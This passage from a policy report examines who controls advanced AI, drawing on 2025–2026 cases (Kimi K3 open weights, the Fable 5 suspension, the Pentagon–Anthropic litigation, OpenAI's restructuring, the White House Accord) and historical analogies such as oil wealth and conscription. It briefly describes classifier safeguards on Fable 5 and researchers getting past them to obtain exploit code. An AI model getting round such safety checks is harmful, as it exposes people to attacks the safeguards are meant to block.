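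AI helped far more with biology done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on three of four tests they beat experts who worked without AI. The models were from the same period as those in the laboratory trial. The study was small, with one group of 10 people and another of 47, but even the low end of its estimate is 2.6 times. The models alone often outperformed the novices using them, so people who learned to rely on them more might improve further.

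The two studies suggest that in mid-2025 a lack of practical skill held novices back more than a lack of knowledge did. This limits the danger only while the skill remains hard to acquire. The need for skill would be less of an obstacle for a trained biologist, or for someone who could pay an automated laboratory to do the work, but neither study tested such people.

### From short trials to whole societies

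*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains that laboratory experiments are better at isolating a cause, while field experiments better show how people behave in their actual work. Neither kind shows what happens once everyone has the tool. Suppose 50 of a town's 100 shops get an assistant that writes better advertisements, and each gains 10% more customers, all from the other 50. A trial would show a large benefit. If all 100 shops had the assistant, the customers would be divided as before and no shop would gain.

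In bargaining, too, the advantage of having a stronger agent disappears when the other side gets an equally good one, which is a reason to spread access. Wages are harder to predict. Cruces and colleagues measured how well people did a task and left effects on the labour market outside their study. An employer who found that most applicants could now do the task might pay less.

Short trials also don't show what winners do with their gains. In Project Deal, everyone started with $100, and the market closed after a week. If two people began with equal savings and a better agent earned one of them 2% more every year, she would be about 80% richer after thirty years. The other person could avoid most of that loss by switching to a better agent after a year or two, if someone would sell him one. No participant in these trials could use her winnings to buy up the chips, shut her rivals out of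 the best models or change the rules of the market. An ordinary advantage would have to grow through steps like these to become decisive power, and the only evidence about them comes from real cases and history.

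## Case reports from 2025 and 2026: access opened, access withheld, public control

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from every customer for more than two weeks. In July the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of a strong model, which nobody can withdraw. Unlike the experiments, such events show how developers, officials and judges behave when control over advanced AI is at stake. But the cases are few, recent and mostly American, and none involved AI that could replace most workers.

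### Kimi K3 and the open-weights letter

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. Until then, the company could have refused a user or withdrawn the model. Publishing the weights gave the public permanent access to a model that was close to the best US models at some coding tasks but far behind them at hacking.

Three days before the weights came out, 25 companies and organisations published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, shared the letter in his first post on X. The signatories warned the US government not to over-restrict open models, which Fortune (2026) took as a sign that they feared it would. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thought the fear was reasonable after what had happened to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June. However, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had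 encouraged open-weight models.

The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta and the defence contractor Palantir. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing, and The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that these companies, as leaders in closed models, would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX signed later. By 3 August Microsoft listed more than 270 signatories, not including Anthropic.

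The closed developers gave up little by signing the letter, because it does not commit anyone to publishing a model. The signatories ask the government to widen access to compute for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions. Many of them, including Nvidia and the large cloud companies, would profit from wider use of open models.

The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that altered copies are hard to trace. They reply that closed models can also be breached or misused, and can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. If most people depend on a few such models, one failure affects them all.

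Anthropic published its position on 27 July. Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but he wanted a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". He also warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States. The open letter's signatories had asked the government to treat distillation as a normal technique and to deal with unlawful copying through narrower laws. This dispute may matter more than the one over a ban, because a crackdown could leave open models legal but further behind closed ones.

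### "Pacing the Frontier" and the question of ownership

"Pacing the Frontier", an appeal by AI companies' employees for tools to slow AI development, came out on 28 July. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison counts 1,324 signatories, among them Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence.

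Companies signed the first letter and individuals signed the second, so OpenAI could support one while its chief scientist supported the other. The two positions are compatible, because someone can want anyone to be able to download today's models and also want companies to automate research more slowly. The positions conflict only if open models bring so many developers near the frontier that an agreement to slow down becomes impossible to enforce.

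Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) objects that neither letter addresses who owns AI. An open-weight release gives the public a corporate product but no say over the data, computers and working conditions behind it. The people who label and check training data, many of them in poorer countries, get no share of the company and no vote. The kind of rules the employees want could make the few companies that build frontier models indispensable in defining the dangers and writing the restrictions. Truthout expects AI to spread throughout society while a small group keeps ownership of the most powerful systems.

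The objection is right that neither letter proposes to change who owns the models or the data centres. Its prediction about the companies' influence is less certain, because legislators could take advice from others when writing the rules. Truthout also accepts that open weights may give organisations in poorer countries some real independence from commercial services. Foreign users of Fable 5 had seen in June how valuable such independence could be.

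The main US measures that followed the letters were voluntary. In August the White House took several AI companies through a framework for reviewing models but did not publish it, so outsiders could not tell how it treated open weights. In September six American companies signed an accord on safety controls, but Moonshot did not. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that would shut out competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

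The European Union had set its rules before Kimi K3 appeared. Its AI Act excuses open-source models from some documentation duties unless it classes them as a systemic risk. By default, that class includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

### Mythos for a few, Fable for everyone else

In April Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking skill, and offered it through Project Glasswing to selected partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Windows Report's *Anthropic Suspends Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Following US Government Order* describes this decision as keeping the company's most advanced capabilities out of public hands.

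The restriction was meant to give defenders time to repair software before attackers had a similar model. But it helps only with software that someone in the programme examines, so a hospital that runs its own unusual system gains nothing unless a partner checks it.

On 9 June Anthropic released the next generation in two versions. Mythos 5 again went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model, went to the public with much stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the safeguards use smaller AI systems, called classifiers, to check each request and answer for signs of dangerous hacking. If a classifier blocks a request, a less capable model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead.

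Anthropic set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, because this also catches attackers who disguise a dangerous request as an innocent one. The company made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and many users complained. Customers also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to study attacks on the safeguards. An independent researcher testing her own software therefore got weaker help than a Glasswing partner doing the same job, and had less privacy than users of earlier models.

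Several large companies that compete with Anthropic could use Mythos, so access was not strictly exclusive. These companies have the skill to notice if Anthropic misuses the model and the money to object. But Anthropic chose the partners, and three of them, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, together already owned more than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If advantages in AI and in compute reinforce each other, giving these companies the best models first could concentrate power further.

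Forethought's proposal for handling dangerous capabilities would also give legislators and independent auditors access. Anthropic promised in June to give designated government partners earlier access to models that advance national-security capabilities. The government bodies it named as collaborators so far, including the Commerce and Treasury departments and the national security agencies, all belong to the executive branch.

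### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's limits on the use of its models had already brought it into conflict with the government. The company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 and was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, talks broke down in September over the terms for using Claude on the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

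Amodei said that the military, not private companies, must make operational decisions, and that his two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. He also argued that today's models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The department objected that a supplier should not be able to stop the military from doing something the law allows. Each side wanted a veto over the other, and in a democracy there is a real case for giving it to elected officials. That case is weaker where the law has not caught up with what AI can do, since surveillance that once would have needed thousands of analysts may now be both practical and lawful.

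Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Days later, on 27 February 2026, he and President Trump instead announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon had 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products, and its contractors could not use them in work for the department. Thubron, in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*, writes that Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive this label, which the government had usually applied to foreign adversaries.

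The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August and made permanent an order she had first issued in March. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) gives her three grounds: the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, given it no hearing beforehand and exceeded its powers under the law it used. The government had justified its decision with a four-page memo that relied mostly on the claim that Anthropic kept secret access to its models after delivery. The government later abandoned that claim.

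Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers. But she saw a contradiction in trying to compel a company's help because it was essential, then calling the company a threat a few days later, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Officials were also still discussing whether to use Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work.

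The appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend the ban while it heard the other case. It described Anthropic's likely losses as mainly financial and gave more weight to the military's needs in wartime. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The law in this case covers the risk that anyone may "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, even if Anthropic's motives were good. It also differed sharply from Lin in finding that the department had acted because of the contract dispute and not Anthropic's public statements.

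National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) warns that the majority's reasoning could apply to ordinary business practices, so that a company might count as a supply-chain risk because it can cut off a customer for not paying or send out software updates. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the government could now use the label against any contractor that enforced a restriction officials disliked.

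The ruling leaves Anthropic free to sell to other federal agencies, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But contractors may not know whether the ban covers, for example, an accounting program that uses Claude and indirectly supports military work, and some may drop Anthropic altogether to be safe.

If the ruling stands, the Pentagon could exclude a supplier for building refusals into its models, whether to enforce contractual limits on government use or to avoid breaking the law. That would weaken two of the proposed defences against a coup. The court noted that Anthropic's reported value had risen above $900 billion after the ban, so the company could afford to lose the work, but a smaller developer that depended on military contracts might have given in.

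The case was still open in late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

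### Who suspended Fable 5, and why

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government several times that it would release Fable 5 on 9 June, and that the government did not object. Two days after the release, Amazon called administration officials with a report by its researchers, who had found a way around the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the events that followed.

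On the morning of Friday 12 June, officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. the company received an order putting both models under export controls. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

Axios says the White House sent the order. But Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed it came from the Commerce Department, and the law firm Steptoe mentions reports of a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Amodei. Most likely, the White House led the pressure on Anthropic and the Commerce Department issued the legal order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of US export-control powers of this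 kind.

The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had described the problem only orally.

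Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert it had shown Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was out of proportion. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask.

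A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously, and that the government would not have acted if the company had fixed it or paused access. An official added that other models were not a comparable threat because they were below Mythos's level. This is a better rationale for the order than the flaws themselves, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, and a harmless way past the safeguards might have been an early sign of a dangerous one. Anthropic says that no tester had found a method that gave broad access to the model's hacking abilities.

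Amazon's role is also hard to interpret. It is a large investor in Anthropic and rents computers to it, but it also sells its own AI. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks.

On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick wrote that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after eighteen days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Project Glasswing's international partners waited longer for Mythos 5 than its American partners.

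DW reports that Lutnick tied the decision to Anthropic's agreement to look for and address security risks. Anthropic added a classifier that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but interrupts ordinary programming work more often. It also promised the government early access to important new models, advance copies of its reports on misuse, and compute for testing and research.

An unnamed person told Axios that the episode had created a "de-facto licensing regime", because companies would be afraid to release a model without the government's approval. An official said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration first. The framework that the White House kept unpublished in August did not make the rules clearer. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Fortune (2026) that this was "baffling" and wrote that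 the country could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to set out a transparent procedure.

The suspension supports the view that states can stop companies. Less than five hours after sending a letter, the government had ended public access to one of the world's most capable models. But Anthropic obeyed, and it was openly selling the model. A company that kept its best AI to itself would be harder to catch. The order also did not bar Anthropic's American employees from using the models, so the public lost access while the developer was free to keep part of its own. This is close to the situation that worries Forethought.

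### OpenAI's foundation

Control by companies or officials leaves out the public. OpenAI's founders intended broader accountability, and in 2015 they set up a non-profit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. The non-profit later created a company that could take investors' money. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the non-profit's control over that company. It dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states.

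OpenAI completed a different restructuring on 28 October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation appoints the company's directors, so it has much more control than its share alone would give it. The foundation's safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model.

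The public has only indirect control under this arrangement. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider the public interest as well as profit, but under Delaware law only sizeable shareholders can sue them if they don't. The foundation chooses its own directors, and at the time of the restructuring nearly all of them also sat on the company's board. Voters elect the two attorneys general, who obtained commitments on safety and governance and can go to court if OpenAI breaks them. This check is binding and changed what OpenAI did in 2025, but it concerns the company's duties as a charity's subsidiary and gives voters no say in which models OpenAI builds or who gets them.

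Altman has kept arguing for dispersed control since the restructuring. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Altman worries fear of AI escaping control could lead people to give up too much liberty for safety.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI business signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a voluntary one-page document. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts it with a June order that set up voluntary government reviews of frontier models before release. Trump described the new approach as "self-policing".

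Each company agreed to four layers of control. It would monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, and an internal team would check that the monitoring worked. An outside auditor would check the monitoring and the internal team's work. An independent committee of the company's board would read the audits and make sure that managers fixed any problems.

The last two layers could be useful, because an auditor may find things that managers missed or want to hide. But the company hires the auditor, and the committee is part of the company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Baker Botts found no formal way to enforce it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving it legal force.

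Officials met the signatories again on 3 December, and the companies agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The White House said only that the companies "will aim to" hold the board review by the same date. The dates at least let outsiders see whether a company has done what it promised.

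Existing law gives the government stronger tools. The FTC is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. But the FTC can act only if a company has broken the law, for example by misleading its customers, and a company could acquire decisive power without misleading anyone.

### Asking the public

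Developers have also asked the public what rules their models should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, invited about a thousand Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the rules that most participants supported. It did not sell that model, but later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

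In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of a survey of about a thousand people in various countries on how its models should behave. It compared their views with its rulebook, the Model Spec, and changed some of the rules where the two differed. It postponed or rejected other changes.

In both cases the company chose the questions and decided which answers to act on, so the public's input was not binding. The exercises still showed the companies where their rules differed from what ordinary people wanted, and anyone who reads the results can see which requests a company turned down. To make public input binding, a law or contract would have to require the company to follow the outcome, or at least to get an independent body's approval before departing from it.

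The questions also limited what these trials could achieve. Participants considered how a chatbot should talk to its users, but nobody asked them whether the company should automate its research, sell models to the army or keep its most capable model for itself, decisions that matter far more to the distribution of power.

### Who could refuse whom

The table compares the decisions by who could have stopped them.

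| Decision | Who made it | Who could stop or reverse it | What wider access changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish Kimi K3's weights | Moonshot | Nobody, once others had copies | Made the decision permanent |
| Restrict Mythos 5 to selected partners | Anthropic | The US government | Nothing yet, but an equally good open model would defeat the restriction |
| Refuse two military uses of Claude | Anthropic | The government, if it had used its power to compel supply | Other suppliers made the refusal easier to get around |
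| Ban Claude from Pentagon work | The Pentagon | The courts | Nothing |
| Put Fable 5 under export controls | The Commerce Department | The courts or Congress | People could switch to other models |
| Restructure OpenAI | OpenAI's board | Two state attorneys general | Nothing |
| Adopt the accord's controls | Six companies and the White House | Any signatory, for itself | Nothing |
| Change a model's rules after public input | The developer | The developer | Nothing |

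Wider access mattered when a model was withheld. Fable 5's users lost it overnight, but they could switch to Anthropic's older models or to competitors' models. The order would not have affected a company running an open model on its own computers. This protection was limited by what the alternatives could do, so anyone who needed abilities that only Fable 5 had was left waiting.

The same protection also covers a government that a developer has refused to serve, so anyone who wants citizens to be able to do without Anthropic has to accept that armies and police forces will be able to as well.

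Access gave nobody a binding say over what a developer or government did with its own AI. Only government bodies with legal authority (the Commerce Department, a court or a state attorney general) overruled a powerful company or department. The Commerce Department gave no public reasons for its order, which took effect within hours. The courts gave reasons but took longer. Lin's final judgment came six months after the announcement against Anthropic, though her temporary order came much sooner. No court ruled on the suspension of Fable 5 before the government lifted it.

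The cases are also a biased sample, because each became public. Anthropic announced the suspension and fought the Pentagon in open court. If a developer quietly agreed to a government's demands, or an official quietly obtained a model without its usual restrictions, the case would not appear on the list. Such arrangements might concentrate power more than any of these disputes, and outsiders would not know to object.

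## Historical comparisons: resource wealth, mass armies and compulsory licensing

The disputes of 2025 and 2026 lasted weeks or months, too short to show how power shifts once rulers stop needing their people. Older cases cover decades. Some governments have relied on oil revenue instead of their citizens' taxes, and the number of soldiers states need has risen and fallen with technology. These cases test whether people's political power depends on rulers needing their money and work. Bell's patents and open-source software test whether opening a technology to everyone weakens the companies that lead in it.

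### Oil and democracy

Political scientist Michael Ross has argued since 2001 that oil helps autocrats stay in power. A ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and reward supporters, so fewer people have a reason to demand a say in government. Ross's review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some types of corruption.

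Comparing countries with and without oil can mislead, because they differ in many other ways. Bad government may also cause dependence on oil, by keeping other industries from growing. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid these problems by following each country over time. They collected data going back to 1800, and their main statistical model covered 163 countries. They found no sign that oil income made countries less democratic. They also examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals individually. As resource income rose, democracy seemed to decline in 8 of them and increase in 19, while 26 showed no clear pattern.

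In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and objected that an oil state can become more democratic than it was and still fall further behind countries without oil, so a country's own past is the wrong comparison. They also thought most of the two centuries could reveal little, because no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, only four did in 1949, and foreign companies kept much of the profit until the 1970s. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced better terms on them. According to one study that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

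The table gives the yearly chance that a country became democratic, by the value of the oil it produced per person.

| Period | Under $100 | At least $100 | At least $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

Before 1980, oil made almost no difference to whether autocracies became democratic. At the rates after 1980, an autocracy without much oil had a 56% chance of becoming democratic over 22 years, compared with 29% for one with at least $100 of oil per person and 15% for one with at least $500. When Andersen and Ross modified Haber and Menaldo's model to let oil's effect differ before and after about 1980, they also found that oil hindered democracy in the later period.

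The size of the effect is uncertain. Andersen and Ross measured democracy on a scale from 0 to 100. In one of their models, about $2,600 of extra oil income per person lowered a country's score by 1 point over five years if the effect began after 1980, and by 4.7 points if it began after 1984. They estimate that oil explains only about 3% of the variation in scores within oil-producing countries after 1984. They also say they cannot prove the nationalisations caused the change, because the data on them are too poor.

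Their reply explains well why a recent effect could be hidden in two centuries of data. But the effect comes from a single period of about 25 years, when many autocracies without oil became democratic. Oil states may have stayed autocratic partly for other reasons, such as having powerful foreign allies who wanted a steady supply of oil.

Andersen and Ross mention other research finding that oil income kept autocracies from becoming democratic but had, on average, no effect on countries that were already democratic. An autocrat with a large income from AI might therefore be harder to remove, but the evidence does not show that a democracy with such an income would become less democratic.

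AI could have a stronger effect than oil, because oil income replaces only taxes. An oil-rich ruler still needs soldiers, police, doctors and engineers, even if some are hired from abroad. AI that replaces labour would provide income and also do these jobs.

It also matters who receives the profits. Oil did little to strengthen local autocrats as long as foreign companies took most of the money. Andersen and Ross think nationalisation gave those autocrats the means to resist the democratic movements of the 1980s and 1990s. If private companies kept most of the profits from AI, the companies would pose more of the danger. A government that nationalised them would gain an independent income, which is the danger described in the resource-curse argument.

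### Norway, Alaska and public funds

All Norwegian adults had been able to vote for more than half a century when the country found its first large oil field in 1969. The state takes 78% of oil companies' profits in tax and owns most of the largest company. Since the 1990s it has paid its oil income into a fund that invests abroad. Governments have broadly followed a rule of spending only the fund's expected return, now estimated at 3% a year, and have kept ordinary taxes high. Norway's government therefore still depends on its taxpayers.

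Alaska gives part of its resource wealth directly to residents. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund, and since 1982 nearly every resident has received a yearly dividend. The constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's payments, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that politicians could set the amount each year. The next governor won office promising larger dividends, but the legislature has usually paid less than the formula used before 2016 would have given.

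Everyone who qualifies for Alaska's dividend gets the same amount, so an official cannot cut off one opponent's payment. This partly addresses the worry that a state could use the income it distributes to punish dissent. But the 2016 veto halved the payment for everyone, even though Alaska has free elections and independent courts. A dividend that replaced wages would need stronger legal protection than Alaska's has.

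Both places had working courts and competitive elections before they had a fund, so they cannot show whether a fund could succeed without them. Kuwait suggests that this depends on what counts as success. It has invested oil income abroad since 1953, when it was an emirate under British protection, and its fund is one of the largest in the world. When Iraq occupied the country in 1990, the foreign investments paid for the government in exile, so the ruling family kept an income without territory or taxpayers. But the fund did not prevent the emir from suspending parliament in 2024.

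A fund can therefore succeed financially under a ruler the public cannot remove, and it may help keep him in power. Andersen and Ross note that most oil-rich countries use such funds to even out their yearly budgets, which shields their political institutions from sudden falls in revenue. Strong institutions make a fund accountable to the public, but nobody has shown that setting up a fund creates them.

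Norway also had an advantage that few governments would have with AI. Its oil lies under its own seabed, so a company that disliked the 78% tax could not take the oil elsewhere. An AI developer can build its next data centre in another country or move its profits there. Most countries have no frontier developer to tax, so they would need a share of foreign companies or a treaty with those companies' home countries.

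### Railways, missiles and the need for soldiers

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected figures on the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 to find out why armies of millions appeared in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and then disappeared. Before railways, an army had to carry its food or take it from the land it crossed, so one of millions would soon have starved. The French Revolution, which many scholars credit for mass armies, gave ordinary men a nation to fight for but did not solve this supply problem.

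France's figures fit the railway explanation better. Its army roughly doubled from about 364,000 men in the 1740s to 800,000 under Napoleon in 1812. By 1918 it had more than five million, over 15% of the population. Across all thirteen powers, each additional thousand kilometres of track was associated with 32,000 to 44,000 more soldiers in wartime, depending on the statistical model.

Onorato and colleagues cite evidence that governments expecting a war tended to take over existing railways but, with a few exceptions, did not build more. This makes it less likely that track looks more important than it was because governments built it in order to have large armies. The result also held in a wider sample of 60 countries after 1816.

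Their evidence on the end of mass armies is weaker. After great powers acquired cruise missiles, which can hit distant targets precisely, the share of their population they mobilised was one to three percentage points smaller. But they also acquired other new weapons in the same period, including nuclear ones, and the effect disappears if the two world wars are left out.

This research supports the idea that technology determines how many soldiers a state needs, but it does not test whether rulers gave those soldiers rights in return for fighting.

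### Conscription and the vote

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, used worldwide data from 1817 onwards to test whether countries with conscription were more likely to extend the vote. They looked at countries where some men still could not vote because of their social class. Without conscription, the chance that the vote would be extended in a given year was about 1.5%, in war or peace. With conscription, it was 2.3% in peacetime and 11.9% in wartime. Over a four-year war, that amounts to a 40% chance with conscription and 6% without.

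Governments seem to have made a bargain, giving the vote to men they were asking to risk their lives. Ingesson and colleagues found no similar effect on reforms that gave only women the vote, which fits this explanation because armies rarely conscripted women. But their data include only 47 extensions of the male vote, so the wartime estimate depends on a small number of reforms.

Conscription did not make a country more likely to become a full democracy, with free elections and a government that answers to voters or a legislature. In Germany, for example, all men over 25 could vote for a parliament after 1871, but the emperor still chose the government.

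Fear of revolution is a rival explanation for the spread of voting rights. Aidt and Jensen, in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, studied European countries between 1820 and 1938 and measured the threat of revolution in each country by revolutionary events in its neighbours. They found strong support for the idea that such threats led governments to extend the vote. Both explanations could be right, and automation would weaken both kinds of pressure.

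Conscript armies also did not protect democracies from coups. Argentina had conscription when its army overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and conscripts took part in the Chilean coup of 1973. Ingesson and colleagues suggest that the attitude of the professional officers matters more than how an army recruits its men, because ordinary soldiers find it hard to organise a joint refusal. If so, much of the protection that automated armies would remove comes from a few thousand officers, and it would be especially important who takes over their role of passing on or refusing orders.

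### War and taxes on the rich

Military service may have brought people economic gains as well as the vote. In *The Conscription of Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage (2010) compared countries that fought in the First World War with countries that did not. Taxes became much more progressive in countries that mobilised mass armies. Without war, neither universal suffrage nor left-wing government had a similar effect. They found the same for inheritance taxes in *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012). According to Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, countries that mobilised for the First World War adopted top income tax rates above 70%, and democracies responded more strongly than other countries.

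Scheve and Stasavage think voters wanted the rich to pay because the poor had done the fighting. But wars also leave governments with enormous debts, and a government that needs money may tax the rich because they have it. The two causes are hard to separate by comparing countries.

Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, tried to separate the effect of debt from that of a sense of unfairness within Britain, where the whole country shared the debt but some places lost far more men than others. He mapped the home addresses of almost 840,000 British soldiers who died in the First World War. Between 1918 and 1935, left-wing parties gained about half a percentage point of the vote for every additional percentage point of a constituency's conscripts who had died. Members of parliament from the areas with the most deaths were also more likely to support taxes that fell mainly on the rich, especially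 if they were Conservatives, whose party traditionally opposed such taxes. The comparison makes it more likely that a sense of unfairness influenced taxation, but Tchaouchev does not rule out that debt did too.

In *War, inequality, and taxation*, Dorr and Shin (2020) used data from up to 18 countries and concluded that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent the increases.

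If these findings carry over to AI, voters in a post-labour economy could find it hard to tax the owners of AI. They would not be making a sacrifice for which they could ask the rich to pay, and the owners might have far more money to fight a tax than the rich had in 1918. People who lost their jobs to machines could still feel that the owners owed them something, but no past case shows whether that feeling would be as strong as the demand for repayment after a war.

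All this research concerns how people gained rights when states needed them more, not whether they lose those rights when states need them less. Since the 1970s the great powers have shrunk their armies, and the democracies among them have not taken the vote away from the men they no longer conscript. High tax rates on top incomes have been less durable. In the United States the top rate fell from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988, though the end of conscription was at most one of many causes. But these democracies still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers, so the end of the mass army removed only one source of their leverage.

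### Bell's patents

In 1949 the US government sued the telephone company AT&T, known as Bell, for shutting rivals out of the market for telephone equipment. Under a 1956 settlement, Bell had to let American companies use all its existing patents without paying royalties. The nearly 8,000 patents covered inventions such as the transistor, the basic component of modern electronics. Bell kept Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment.

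*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compares citations of Bell's patents with citations of similar patents that the settlement did not affect. A patent cites the earlier ones it builds on, so citations roughly measure how much later work an invention has inspired. Citations of Bell's patents rose after 1956, and small and young companies accounted for much of the increase.

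The increase occurred only outside telecommunications. A company that used Bell's patents to design a better telephone exchange had few potential customers, because Bell's own local companies ran most of the country's telephones and bought their equipment from Western Electric. A company that used the transistor in a hearing aid or a computer did not need Bell as a customer. Free access to the technology helped newcomers in markets that Bell did not control, but Bell kept its hold on its own market until the government broke up the company in 1984.

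The free patents may not explain the whole increase. The settlement also kept Bell out of most businesses other than telecommunications, so a new computer company knew it would not have to compete with Bell. That assurance may have led to some of the later inventions.

Forcing AI developers to share their models might produce a similar division. Makers of medical devices or farm machinery could build on the models and sell to customers the developers do not control. A new company selling an office assistant would find it harder to compete if most offices already used programs from an established company with its own AI. To help the new company, the government would also have to stop the established one from favouring its own assistant in its programs.

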